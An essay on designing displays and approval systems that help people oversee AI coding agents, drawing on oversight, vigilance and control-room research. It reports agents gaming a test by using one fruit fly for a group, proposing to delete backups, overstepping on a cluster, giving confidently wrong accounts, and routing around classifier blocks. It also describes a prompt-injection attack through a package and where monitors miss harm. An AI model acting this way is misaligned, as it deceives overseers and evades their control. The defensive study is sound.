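# Designing displays that keep human overseers of AI agents thinking ahead

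## What overseers of AI agents do, and three ways to show them the work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes a goal in ordinary words, breaks it into steps and carries them out by running code, editing files and calling other software. The overseer is the person responsible for noticing when an agent goes wrong and stepping in. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening in it, and they judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Some oversight is slow, as when developers study weeks of aggregate data and then retrain or redesign the system. Screens for overseers matter most in what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight, where a person can still halt or override the system before it does damage.

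Overseers of AI agents mostly learn of trouble from an approval request or an alert, or by asking. Control rooms and air traffic centres have long shown everyone on shift a picture of the whole operation. Would a similar picture help overseers anticipate trouble?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to a summary by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the provider of a system must choose appropriate oversight measures, such as human-machine interface tools, and the organisation that deploys it must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act contains few technical specifications, so designers have wide latitude. An amendment moved the start of the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others,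 according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" in The National Law Review (July 2026). Ordinary coding agents may well fall outside the high-risk category.

### An hour with three agents

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in a Microsoft research organisation who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight usually had three sessions going, and one gave small isolated jobs to as many as 20 sessions in the cloud. Half were PhD interns and all were experienced users, so their accounts may not fit developers in general. The hour described next is invented, but some of its mishaps come from those accounts.

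At 9:00 a developer starts three agents. One adds an export button to a web page, one copies customer records into a new database, and one writes tests. She gives the export agent a large window and puts the others in small ones at the side. At 9:10 the test-writing agent stops with a question, but she is reading the export code and doesn't notice until 9:30. To answer, she has to remember what she originally told that agent. Interviewed developers described both problems. One said, "When I come across [an]other session it's stuck there." Another returned to a window and could neither remember nor find the instructions.

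Meanwhile the records agent runs without errors. By 9:20 it has copied 30% of the records and used 45% of the free disk space. Nobody compares the two figures. At those rates the disk will be full at about 9:44, with a third of the records still to copy. At 9:42 the agent proposes deleting a folder of old backups to make room.

Carelessness doesn't explain much of this. Ten of the 14 developers had arranged their windows to keep every agent in view, but Long and colleagues found that turning away from an agent even briefly often led to missed updates, whatever the layout. Agents also write faster than anyone can read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, against about five for an adult reader. Three agents writing at once therefore produce text about twenty times as fast as the overseer can read it. The reading she does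 manage is also tiring. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) describes engineers making more small decisions per task, switching constantly between prompting and reviewing, and weighing alternatives that all look correct on the surface.

RISE's *The Control Room for Agentic AI* quotes Sverker Janson, who directs applied AI research at the Swedish institute, as having seven agent terminals open at once. His colleague Laurynas Adomaitis calls this a "very poor" interface. It doesn't show what each agent is doing, how far along it is or how its work relates to the others'.

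The developers in Long and colleagues' interviews named four things that made them step in: an agent finishing, a request for clarification, an error, and an unexpected delay, such as a deployment that should take two or three minutes but is still running after ten. They missed requests and errors most consistently. Only noticing a delay requires foresight, because the overseer must already have an idea of how long the task should take. None of the four would have drawn attention to the disk at 9:20.

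Some failures give no signal. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) followed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on its own routine tasks. One task was to calculate each fruit fly's average speed with a light on and with it off, then average across the flies. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within tolerance and the agent passed. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

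From such cases Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight of agents needs four things: adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of what it is doing, meaningful control over it, and timely intervention. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is no use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Yet builders tend to supply intervention first, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. Passi and Singh also say that good oversight requires the ability to anticipate failure, which seems to favour a display that is always in view. But they want systems to offer cues that people can act on without monitoring an agent continuously, and a display that demanded constant watching would not meet that requirement.

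### Who decides when the overseer looks

In alert-driven oversight, the overseer attends to other things until the system signals. One form is an approval queue, a list of individual agent actions that each wait for a person to allow or refuse them. In the invented hour, the overseer's first sign of the disk problem is the 9:42 request to delete some old backups. The request is accurate, but it looks like housekeeping and includes nothing about the copying job outgrowing the disk. By then, two other agents also need her attention.

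Query-based oversight leaves the overseer to decide when to search logs or question a tool, and what to ask. At 9:25 she asks how the copying is going and is correctly told that it is about 37% done with no errors. She would learn about the disk only if she asked about it, and by the time she thought to ask, she would have done much of the diagnosis herself. The advantage of querying is that she can investigate any suspicion in as much detail as the records contain. Those records can be long. In one case that Passi and Singh cite, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a single question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

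A continuous display shows the state of the agents' work all the time, without an alert or a request. The overseer still decides when to look, but she needs only a glance and no particular question in mind. Suppose the display plots two lines, records copied and disk space used. By 9:10 the disk line is visibly steeper, and anyone who extends both lines can see that the disk will fill before the job ends. The warning interval is the time between the first visible sign of trouble and harm that cannot be undone. Here it lasts 32 minutes, from 9:10 to the deletion at 9:42. With the approval queue, the overseer has only the very end of that interval to act. With the query tool, she has nearly all of it if she asks the right question, and with the display she has all of it if she looks.

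That depends on someone having thought to show disk space on the screen. A display that showed only a green "running" mark for each agent would have stayed green until 9:42. Working tools also combine the arrangements. For example, the dashboard that Long and colleagues built keeps a card for every agent in view, and a card blinks when its agent needs an answer.

### Looking ahead, and what wears it down

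At 9:20 the overseer lacked what researchers on pilots and plant operators call situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the definition that the human factors researcher Mica Endsley gave in 1988, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. For the disk, the first level is seeing that 45% of the space has gone. The second is understanding that this is too much for 30% of the records, and the third is expecting the disk to be full at 9:44. Anticipatory judgment also includes working out what to do before anything signals a problem. At 9:20 the overseer could easily pause the job and add storage.

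The National Academies cite a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, but that count doesn't show how many other studies found no link. They also note that some automated operations run too fast for anyone to be expected to step in before an error occurs, so people can only switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards. A display can't help an overseer anticipate a failure if the warning leaves her too little time to think.

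People also get worse at watching over time. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. His experiments established the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection the longer a person watches for rare events. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research since. Mackworth found a robust decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to be extra attentive had no effect.

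Researchers still disagree about exactly what declines. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell signals from noise, distinguishes an observer's sensitivity from the criterion, which is how sure the observer has to be before reporting a signal. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the signal and noise distributions in units of their spread. A loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion both reduce detections, but a stricter criterion should also reduce false alarms. In many vigilance experiments false alarms are already near zero and can barely fall, so a stricter criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate discuss another possibility, that people stop attending for stretches of the watch.

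These are different problems for a designer. Reluctant observers might need an easy way to report a doubt, whereas a clearer picture doesn't help people who have stopped looking at it. Klein and Feltmate advise caution in applying laboratory results to real work, and an overseer with three busy agents has more to watch than someone monitoring an empty radar screen. The decrement is more likely to affect overseers during long, quiet runs.

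People who have been watching automation instead of doing the work intervene more slowly or less well, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which thirty people did a simulated control task at various levels of automation. Under normal conditions, automation helped them most when it carried out decisions. When the automation failed, people who no longer carried out decisions themselves recovered less well. Coding agents also take over this part of the work.

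*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that designers of process plants and flight decks automate what they can and leave people the rest, including watching for rare faults and taking over when one occurs. People cannot keep watching effectively for much more than half an hour. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice and an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture, while a person who has to act quickly on an automated plant has very little information to start from. Automatic control can even hide a fault by correcting for it, so that no trend appears until the fault is beyond control.

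Bainbridge also had doubts about keeping the state of the work on display, though the points above seem to support it. She argued that operators will not watch a screen if failure is very improbable, and that a computer that can calculate the proper values for a display could monitor them itself and raise the alarm. The second point is plainly right for the disk, since a few lines of code could do this once somebody had thought of the limit. It is much harder to write an alarm in advance for an agent that treats one fly as the whole group. A continuous display is therefore justified mainly by problems that leave visible traces but that nobody has foreseen well enough to write an alarm for.

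### The flight progress strip

Much of the evidence about shared displays comes from air traffic control, particularly from the flight progress strip, a paper or electronic slip with one aircraft's flight data. According to NATS's *ATC Explained flight progress strips* (2026), each strip shows the aircraft's callsign and type, departure point and destination, route, and the altitude and speed the controller has cleared. Controllers arrange the strips in bays or columns that follow the flow of traffic, so a strip's position shows, for example, whether an aircraft is inbound or preparing to descend. They update each strip as they give instructions, so the next controller to handle the aircraft has a current record. Electronic strips have largely replaced paper ones.

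Mackay's *Is Paper Safer?* describes four months with a team of controllers near Paris who worked with paper strips beside the radar. In one scene, a controller talks to a pilot with his fingers on two strips he is comparing, while a colleague at the same position reaches for a new strip during a telephone call to another centre. Each can follow what the other is doing without interrupting. These controllers worked for at most two hours before a break of at least half an hour, so the strips never had to hold anyone's attention for a whole shift.

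### A claim that could fail

The claim to test is that overseers with the same agents and staffing predict trouble earlier and more accurately from a continuous shared display than from an approval queue or a query tool. An experimenter can stop overseers at set moments, ask what will go wrong next, in which agent and by when, and compare their answers with what happens. A prediction is earlier if more of the warning interval is left when the overseer makes it. The experimenter also has to count false predictions, because otherwise an overseer who predicted trouble in every agent would score well for earliness.

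Output is no substitute for this measure. In a trial with 16 developers, Long and colleagues' combination of a planning tool, log and dashboard raised the rate of completed tasks by 63%, but it did not significantly improve participants' sense of control or of success in redirecting the agents.

Several results would count against the claim. Overseers with the display might predict trouble no earlier than those with a queue, even when the signs were on the screen. They might do better for the first half hour and then lose the advantage. An alarm fed with the same data might do just as well, in which case the benefit came from the data and the display would be unnecessary. Or a team sharing one display might agree on a wrong reading that separate views would have exposed.

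Designers often bundle "continuous" with "shared" and "ecological", but each property needs its own evidence. Long and colleagues' dashboard is continuous but serves one developer. A team's incident log is shared, but people open it only when they need it. Ecological interface design is a method that makes the goals, limits and causal relations of the work directly visible, as when a display sets free disk space against the records that still have to fit on it. A wall of scrolling terminals would be continuous and shared but not ecological. Controllers also write on strips and move them about, so a benefit found with strips might come from the handling. If a team replaced its approval queue with an ecological wall display and its predictions improved, it would not know which of these changes caused the improvement. Putting an existing dashboard on a shared screen is also much quicker than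 analysing the limits and causal relations of the agents' work, which an ecological display requires.

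## What approval queues and alerts do to judgment

Unlike any display, an approval queue has the advantage of making the agent wait. In the invented hour, the old backups are safe while the 9:42 request to delete them is unanswered. How much a designer should leave in the queue depends on what overseers do while the agent waits.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired them through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run even if approved.

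Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused a dangerous command. Auto mode, in which a second language model reviews actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue explains the smaller part of the failure. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so shorter sessions or more breaks would at best return them to that level. Testers also stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier mistakenly allowed. Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

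These numbers have several limitations. The testers weren't working in their own code and had nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier. It doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, or how many had already seen 50 prompts when the dangerous one appeared. If the timing of the dangerous prompt wasn't random, the group that saw it late may include more than its share of fast clickers. Every tester saw commands one at a time, so the results are evidence against long runs of single-command prompts but don't show whether a continuous display would do better.

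People can do much better than 13.6% in easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry allowed or refused each of 18 actions in a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required. They may have done better because the prompts described each action in plain words, because there were few prompts, or because more than a third of the actions were improper.

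### How people escape the prompts

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. How people avoid the prompts is more revealing. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same habit in complaints about agents, where 80 of 290 reports involved users who had switched on automatic approval.

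Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of being faster. Most respondents (76.6%) said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, so designers shouldn't rely heavily on people's reports that they check risky requests more closely.

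Some evidence from real work suggests that the classifier is safer than the manual approval it replaces. Anthropic re-graded sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, since users chose their own modes and a model did the grading. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to the current version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

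Users who stop approving each action don't necessarily stop overseeing the agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. Part of the rise in interruptions may occur because an agent that never pauses gives its user more occasions to interrupt it. Still, these users are already trying to do the kind of monitoring that a continuous display would support.

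### Why plans meet more resistance

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its single requests. Part of the gap arises because rejecting a plan can simply mean asking for changes. In Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the option for refusing a plan reads "No, keep planning", and the user then tells the agent what to change. Some of the 39% must be ordinary revisions, such as a request to use a different library. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejections stopped something harmful.

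Plans may also draw more scrutiny because they are rarer than commands, larger, or easier to reason about. Rarity alone looks like a weak explanation. Another 35 people in Yan's study wrote standing rules before the simulated day began, which cut their prompts from 18 to about 11. They approved 67% of the improper actions that reached them, compared with 40% for the people who saw every prompt. The comparison is rough because each person's rules determined which actions became prompts, but fewer prompts didn't guarantee more care.

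The best evidence on larger decisions concerns pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that a reviewer accepts or sends back. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests from AI agents. Reviewers approved 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Both rates are far below 97%, though many of the remaining reviews were only comments. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the number of comments they left on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The study had no direct measure of code quality, and better agents would justify some of the extra approvals. Even so, a designer can't assume that larger decisions are immune to habit.

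The remaining explanation, ease of reasoning, is probably the main one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what different approval prompts show. Plans and previews of file changes give the most information, while most prompts in working products show one line of raw command, which gives the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports partly to uninformative prompts. Its example is a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. A developer can compare a plan with what she wanted, but she has to work out a command's effects before she can judge it. None of these studies varied frequency, size and wording separately, so the question is still open.

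A queue of plans could have helped with the disk. If the plan for the records job had listed the space it needed next to the space available, the overseer might have refused it at 9:00. But a plan contains only what the agent could foresee in advance. If the records took twice the expected space, the approved plan wouldn't show this, and in Claude Code the session may already be running in auto mode by then.

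Refusal has a weakness too, because if the overseer rejects the deletion at 9:42, the agent may look for something else to delete. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people reject either a single action or a whole approach. Here, the overseer needs to be able to rule out deletion as a way of making room.

### Why alerts lose credibility

Software could screen the actions and alert the overseer only to the suspicious ones, but because dangerous actions are rare, most alerts may be false. Suppose agents take 1,000 actions, of which 5 are dangerous, and a detector catches 89% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. On average, it flags 4.45 dangerous actions and 19.9 of the 995 safe ones. The overseer gets about 24 alerts, and about 18% of them are real.

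The share of alerts that are real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *d* is the share of dangerous actions that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of safe actions that it flags by mistake. When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* makes most alerts false.

The 89% detection rate comes from Anthropic's planted commands, while the 2% false alarm rate is an assumption. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false alarm rate of only 0.4% on 10,000 real actions in its employees' sessions. But 5 dangerous actions in 1,000 may be too many. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agent actions on its public interface were irreversible, but that category includes actions such as emailing a customer, and most of them are presumably harmless. The table keeps detection at 89% and varies the other two figures.

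| Dangerous actions per 1,000 | False alarm rate | Alerts per 1,000 actions | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 24 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 8 | 53% |
| 1 | 2% | 21 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 5 | 18% |

An overseer in the first row checks four or five false alarms for every real one. If alerts arrive independently, the chance that any five in a row are all false is more than one in three. She can reasonably learn to dismiss alerts quickly, but she will then dismiss real ones too. The detector also misses about one dangerous action per 2,000 actions, and a screen with no alerts may lead her to think there are none.

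Operators who don't believe a warning can override the safeguard it triggers. Cochran's *Managing Abnormal Situations in the Process Industries I* describes a chemical plant where a level reading had triggered safety interlocks, which stopped a batch from starting. The operator didn't believe the reading, so he overrode the interlock, and the reactor exploded. One accident can't establish that earlier false alarms taught him to distrust the instrument, but it shows how much depends on whether people believe a signal.

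Credible alerts don't solve the whole problem either. For a third group of 44 people in Yan's study, a model let 8 of the 18 actions run and sent the other 10 to the participants for approval, including all 7 improper ones. Although 70% of these alerts were therefore correct, participants still approved 46% of the improper actions. Much of this was harmless, since most participants were happy for the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, but the figure is still 40% without that action. Some people may have wanted the travel insurance or the lounge pass, and no real money was at stake. Still, an alert only directs attention to an action, and the person also needs enough information to see what is wrong with it.

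Auto mode sends blocks to the agent first, so most false alarms don't interrupt a person. When the classifier blocks something, the agent usually tries another route, and the system brings in a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. But this means the overseer may not notice that an agent has been attempting things it shouldn't.

### Alarm floods

The calculation above assumes that alerts arrive one at a time. In a plant, one fault can push many measurements past their limits at once and set off an alarm for each. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, use the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant as their example. A pump failed, the reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve that had opened to lower the pressure stuck open, letting coolant escape. Hundreds of alarms and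 warnings went off in a very short time. The operators coped by concentrating on several wrong hypotheses and ignoring information that didn't fit them, and the core partly melted.

None of those alarms indicated that the valve was open. No instrument showed the coolant level in the core either, so the operators inferred it from the level in another vessel, the pressurizer, which looked acceptable. The accident is therefore also a warning for designers of continuous displays, because a reading that is always in view can mislead people if they use it in place of the one they need.

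Agents that share resources could produce a similar flood on a smaller scale. If all three agents in the invented hour wrote to the same disk, they would all begin to fail at 9:44. The overseer would see errors from the web page, the tests and the database within seconds, and those errors might not show that the copying job was the cause.

### Where alerts work well

Alerts suit hazards that are fast and easy to define. Anthropic describes an agent on its own systems that tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed the training work of hundreds of processors. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Even with an excellent display, a person would have had little chance of stopping them in time.

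Alerts also let the overseer do other work between them. The vigilance decrement is much less of a concern because software does the monitoring.

An alert about a fast hazard is useful only if the system waits for the operator's response before acting. Cummings and colleagues explain that the Patriot missile system can either require an operator to approve each launch or fire unless the operator vetoes it. Crews typically left it in the veto mode, which gave them about 15 seconds to intervene. That was too short to sort out false radar targets or establish whether an aircraft was friendly. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and targeted a third. Yan suggests a short countdown with a cancel button for agents' actions, but only for actions that people can reverse, a restriction that the Patriot record supports.

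Blocking requests are still worth having for irreversible actions, provided they are few and each states the action's consequences. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped. Anthropic writes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

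### Hazards that nobody specified

An alarm needs a rule that someone has thought of in advance. For example, the list of actions that Claude Code's classifier blocks by default grew in at least five software releases, according to Anthropic's documentation. Later additions include disabling a test that guards security behaviour, and deleting files when the classifier can't tell which files the command refers to. Until a release added these rules, agents could take such actions unless a more general rule covered them.

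A language model can apply general rules more flexibly than a fixed threshold. Auto mode's classifier also checks whether the user authorised an action, which catches some cases nobody listed. But it evaluates each action separately and receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the output of those commands so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence its decision. The classifier doesn't check edits to files inside the project.

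In the invented hour, auto mode would probably block the deletion at 9:42 and save the backups, because its default list includes irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. But nothing at 9:20 would have triggered the classifier, because the user had asked for the copying, each command was legitimate, and the disk figures appeared only in output that the classifier doesn't receive. The job would still fail at 9:44. The agent that used one fruit fly to represent a whole group would also get past the classifier, since its shortcut was a few lines of ordinary analysis code.

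Attackers can exploit the same gap. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant approval clicks, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) he asks for more independent confirmation. As a test case, he describes a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests. The program that fetches them steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this.

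A designer could tell a model to flag anything that looks doubtful, but this would produce many more false alarms. Anthropic's classifier has a quick first stage that is told to err on the side of blocking. On its own, this stage misses 6.6% of real cases of overstepping but flags 8.5% of safe actions. If 5 in 1,000 actions were dangerous, an overseer who received every flag would get about 89 alerts per 1,000 actions, and about 5% of them would be real.

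## Studying what skilled monitors do between alarms

To help overseers catch problems that no alarm covers, designers first have to find out what good overseers look at when no alarm is active, and why. Nuclear power plants are a good place to learn this because their operators spend most of their time watching a plant that is running normally.

### Problem solving on a quiet shift

In *'Finishing the Interface Design'*, a talk about field research in control rooms, Roth describes a common assumption that normal operation is placid and that monitoring it is a vigilance task, much like watching a radar screen for submarines. To check this, she and her colleagues observed and interviewed operators at two Canadian plants. One had an older control room made up almost entirely of hard-wired instruments, and the other was newer and had slightly more computer technology. *Operator monitoring during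 normal operations* (1997), an early paper on this research, gives a total of 27 operators and over 200 hours.

In *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant*, Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) conclude that the hard part was picking out the findings that mattered on noisy panels and following them up, rather than spotting a faint abnormal sign on quiet ones. A report by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, adds that operators could look at thousands of parameters, and that they fit their monitoring around the other work of running the plant. Roth therefore considers monitoring closer to problem solving than to vigilance.

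A designer could make signals brighter if overseers mainly missed faint ones, but putting more on the screen can make things worse if they mainly struggle with noise. Text scrolling in three terminals changes constantly, and almost none of those changes would have helped the developer in the invented hour notice the disk.

The field studies don't rule out a vigilance decrement in control rooms. The NRC report draws on them and still lists vigilance among the factors that affect detection. Researchers also can't tell from observation how much trouble the operators missed, and their presence may have made the operators more active than usual.

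### How operators finish the design

Operators in both control rooms altered the interfaces they were given. They made important information easier to notice, removed or reduced meaningless changes, and created information that the designers had not intended the panels to provide. Roth calls this "finishing the design". *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant* adds that operators shifted some of their thinking onto the interface. This illustrates distributed cognition, the view that remembering and reasoning are shared between people and their tools.

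The developer with three agents could do all of this at 9:20. She could hide the line that the records agent prints for every record it copies, and keep a reading of disk space at the top of her screen. She could also divide the percentage of free space used (45) by the percentage of records copied (30) to find that the whole job needs 1.5 times the space available. She could then set a timer for 9:30 so that she doesn't have to remember to check again.

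Each of these workarounds is evidence of something the display lacks. If several overseers keep the same figure pinned in a corner, it probably belongs there by default. But designers can't predict every adjustment a particular day will require, so overseers also need to be able to pin, hide and combine things themselves. A completely fixed layout would prevent the kinds of adjustments the nuclear operators used to cope.

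### From panels to screens

In *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001) report a further study, in which they watched 11 operators for about 88 hours in a newer, computer-based control room. The operators' strategies were much like those used in the older rooms, but they usually carried them out through different behaviour.

*More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, another paper from the research programme, explains part of the difference. Operators in the computer-based room needed to know more about the interface itself, as distinct from the plant. Operators using hard-wired panels had to add possibilities that the design lacked, while those using computers had to narrow the possibilities to get information that suited the situation. A panel keeps every instrument in one place whether or not it is relevant, but a computer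 can show almost anything, so operators have to choose what to display.

Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, describes operators with three or four screens on their desks, and some systems with 1,000 detailed displays and 20 overviews. Operators can get lost among these displays and lose their overall picture of the plant, a problem known as the keyhole effect. Another NRC report calls retrieving information and arranging screens "interface management tasks", and warns that they may sometimes become excessive and affect safety. The operators in the newer control room also kept their workload within what they could handle, so searching for the right screen probably takes some of the time they would otherwise spend thinking about the plant.

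Overseers of coding agents face a severe form of the computer operator's problem, because most have no fixed panel. To see the free disk space, a developer has to open another terminal and type a command. A display for her should start with a few views that stay in the same place and that she can adjust with little effort. Controlled experiments are needed to establish how much such an overview improves performance, since field studies can't.

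### What starts a look

The nuclear researchers combined their findings into a model that emphasises what they call knowledge-driven monitoring, in which operators look at something because of what they already know or expect. *Operator monitoring during normal operations* reports that the model applies equally to normal running and emergencies. The NRC, citing later work by the same researchers, lists the states of instruments, alarms and written procedures as the cues that the control room itself supplies.

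Operators may therefore look because something in the room has changed, because a procedure requires a check, or because they have reasoned that they should. During the records job, the developer might see an error message, follow a team rule to inspect every database copy after ten minutes, or remember a similar job that once filled a disk. An approval queue provides only the first kind of prompt. The team rule works without a signal, but someone had to foresee the need for it. If neither an alarm nor a procedure covers a problem, the developer will look for it only if she thinks to do so herself.

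Her reasoning can also lead her to check the wrong thing. The NRC report uses a theory in which a person's current explanation of events, called a frame, determines which data they look for, and the data then confirm or change the frame. Suppose the developer thinks the main risk is a slow network. She checks the copying speed, finds it normal and goes back to her own work. A query tool would falsely reassure her too. A continuous display could put the disk figures next to the copying speed, so she might notice a disk problem while checking the network. This is a reason to expect such a display to help, but the field studies didn't measure whether it does.

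### Developers mostly plan and review

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All the developers used software agents at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Unlike the nuclear researchers, Dhanorkar and colleagues relied on people's accounts of their work instead of observing it.

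The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions and lists of things it must never delete. They drafted plans with it, questioned its choices and divided large jobs into pieces they could test separately. If a plan kept missing the point, one developer wrote the crucial piece of code and gave it to the agent. After the run they reviewed the result, the form of oversight they discussed most. One approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that relied on someone knowing exactly how the code worked.

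They rarely watched the agent in between. Most never looked at its reasoning, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between." Those who noticed trouble during a run relied on rough cues, such as an unusually long run or a large number of conversational turns. One had learned to expect an agent to start "doing random things" after 30 minutes to an hour.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this is because their interviewees gave agents small, mostly simple tasks that finished quickly, so a glance or a final review was often enough. That is sensible for a short job whose result the developer can throw away, and a designer shouldn't build a display to make people watch such a job. The developers also anticipated trouble by imagining failures in advance and setting limits to prevent them.

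Other parts of the same interviews suggest that the tools are also to blame, because watching an agent has little value when its explanations are unreliable and the controls barely work. One developer said an agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10% of the time but always sounded very confident. Two developers found correcting an agent mid-run inefficient and unreliable, and one of them now stops the agent, rewrites the instructions and starts again.

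The small tasks may be a response to this. One developer said that following and criticising every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast", and so turned to careful planning, using a system of detailed specifications that an agent could follow without supervision.

People also seem to watch more when they run more agents. Long and colleagues' interviewees, who ran several agents at once, mostly tried to keep all of them in view. They were different people answering different questions, so the comparison is loose. Still, short tasks seem to make monitoring unnecessary, and poor tools seem to discourage it on longer ones.

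A designer can test whether the work or the tools explain this behaviour by varying job length and display separately. The same developers would oversee short and long jobs, sometimes with their usual windows and sometimes with a new display, while an observer counted how often they looked without being prompted by a signal. The work would be the better explanation if they looked more often during longer jobs on either display, and the tools would be if they looked more often with the new display on jobs of the same length. The count would help explain the behaviour but wouldn't show whether the display was worth having, because people can look more often without predicting better.

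When reviewing finished work they hadn't watched, many of the interviewed developers also assumed that the agent's plan accurately described what it had done and that passing tests guaranteed the code was correct. A display could check the first assumption by marking where the work departed from the plan.

### Sitting with overseers

The nuclear studies suggest a procedure that a small team can carry out. An observer sits with each of several overseers for about a working day. The overseers should include people whom colleagues trust to catch trouble early, and the tasks they oversee should be long enough for something to go wrong partway through. The observer would have little to record during the short tasks that Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees described.

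The observer records every time the overseer checks something about the agents' work without an alert, a request or a question from someone else. This includes checking a disk monitor or a billing page as well as an agent's window. For each check, the observer notes what prompted it, what the overseer wanted to find out and whether she did. The observer also records pinned windows, handwritten notes, timers and anything the overseer learns by listening to colleagues.

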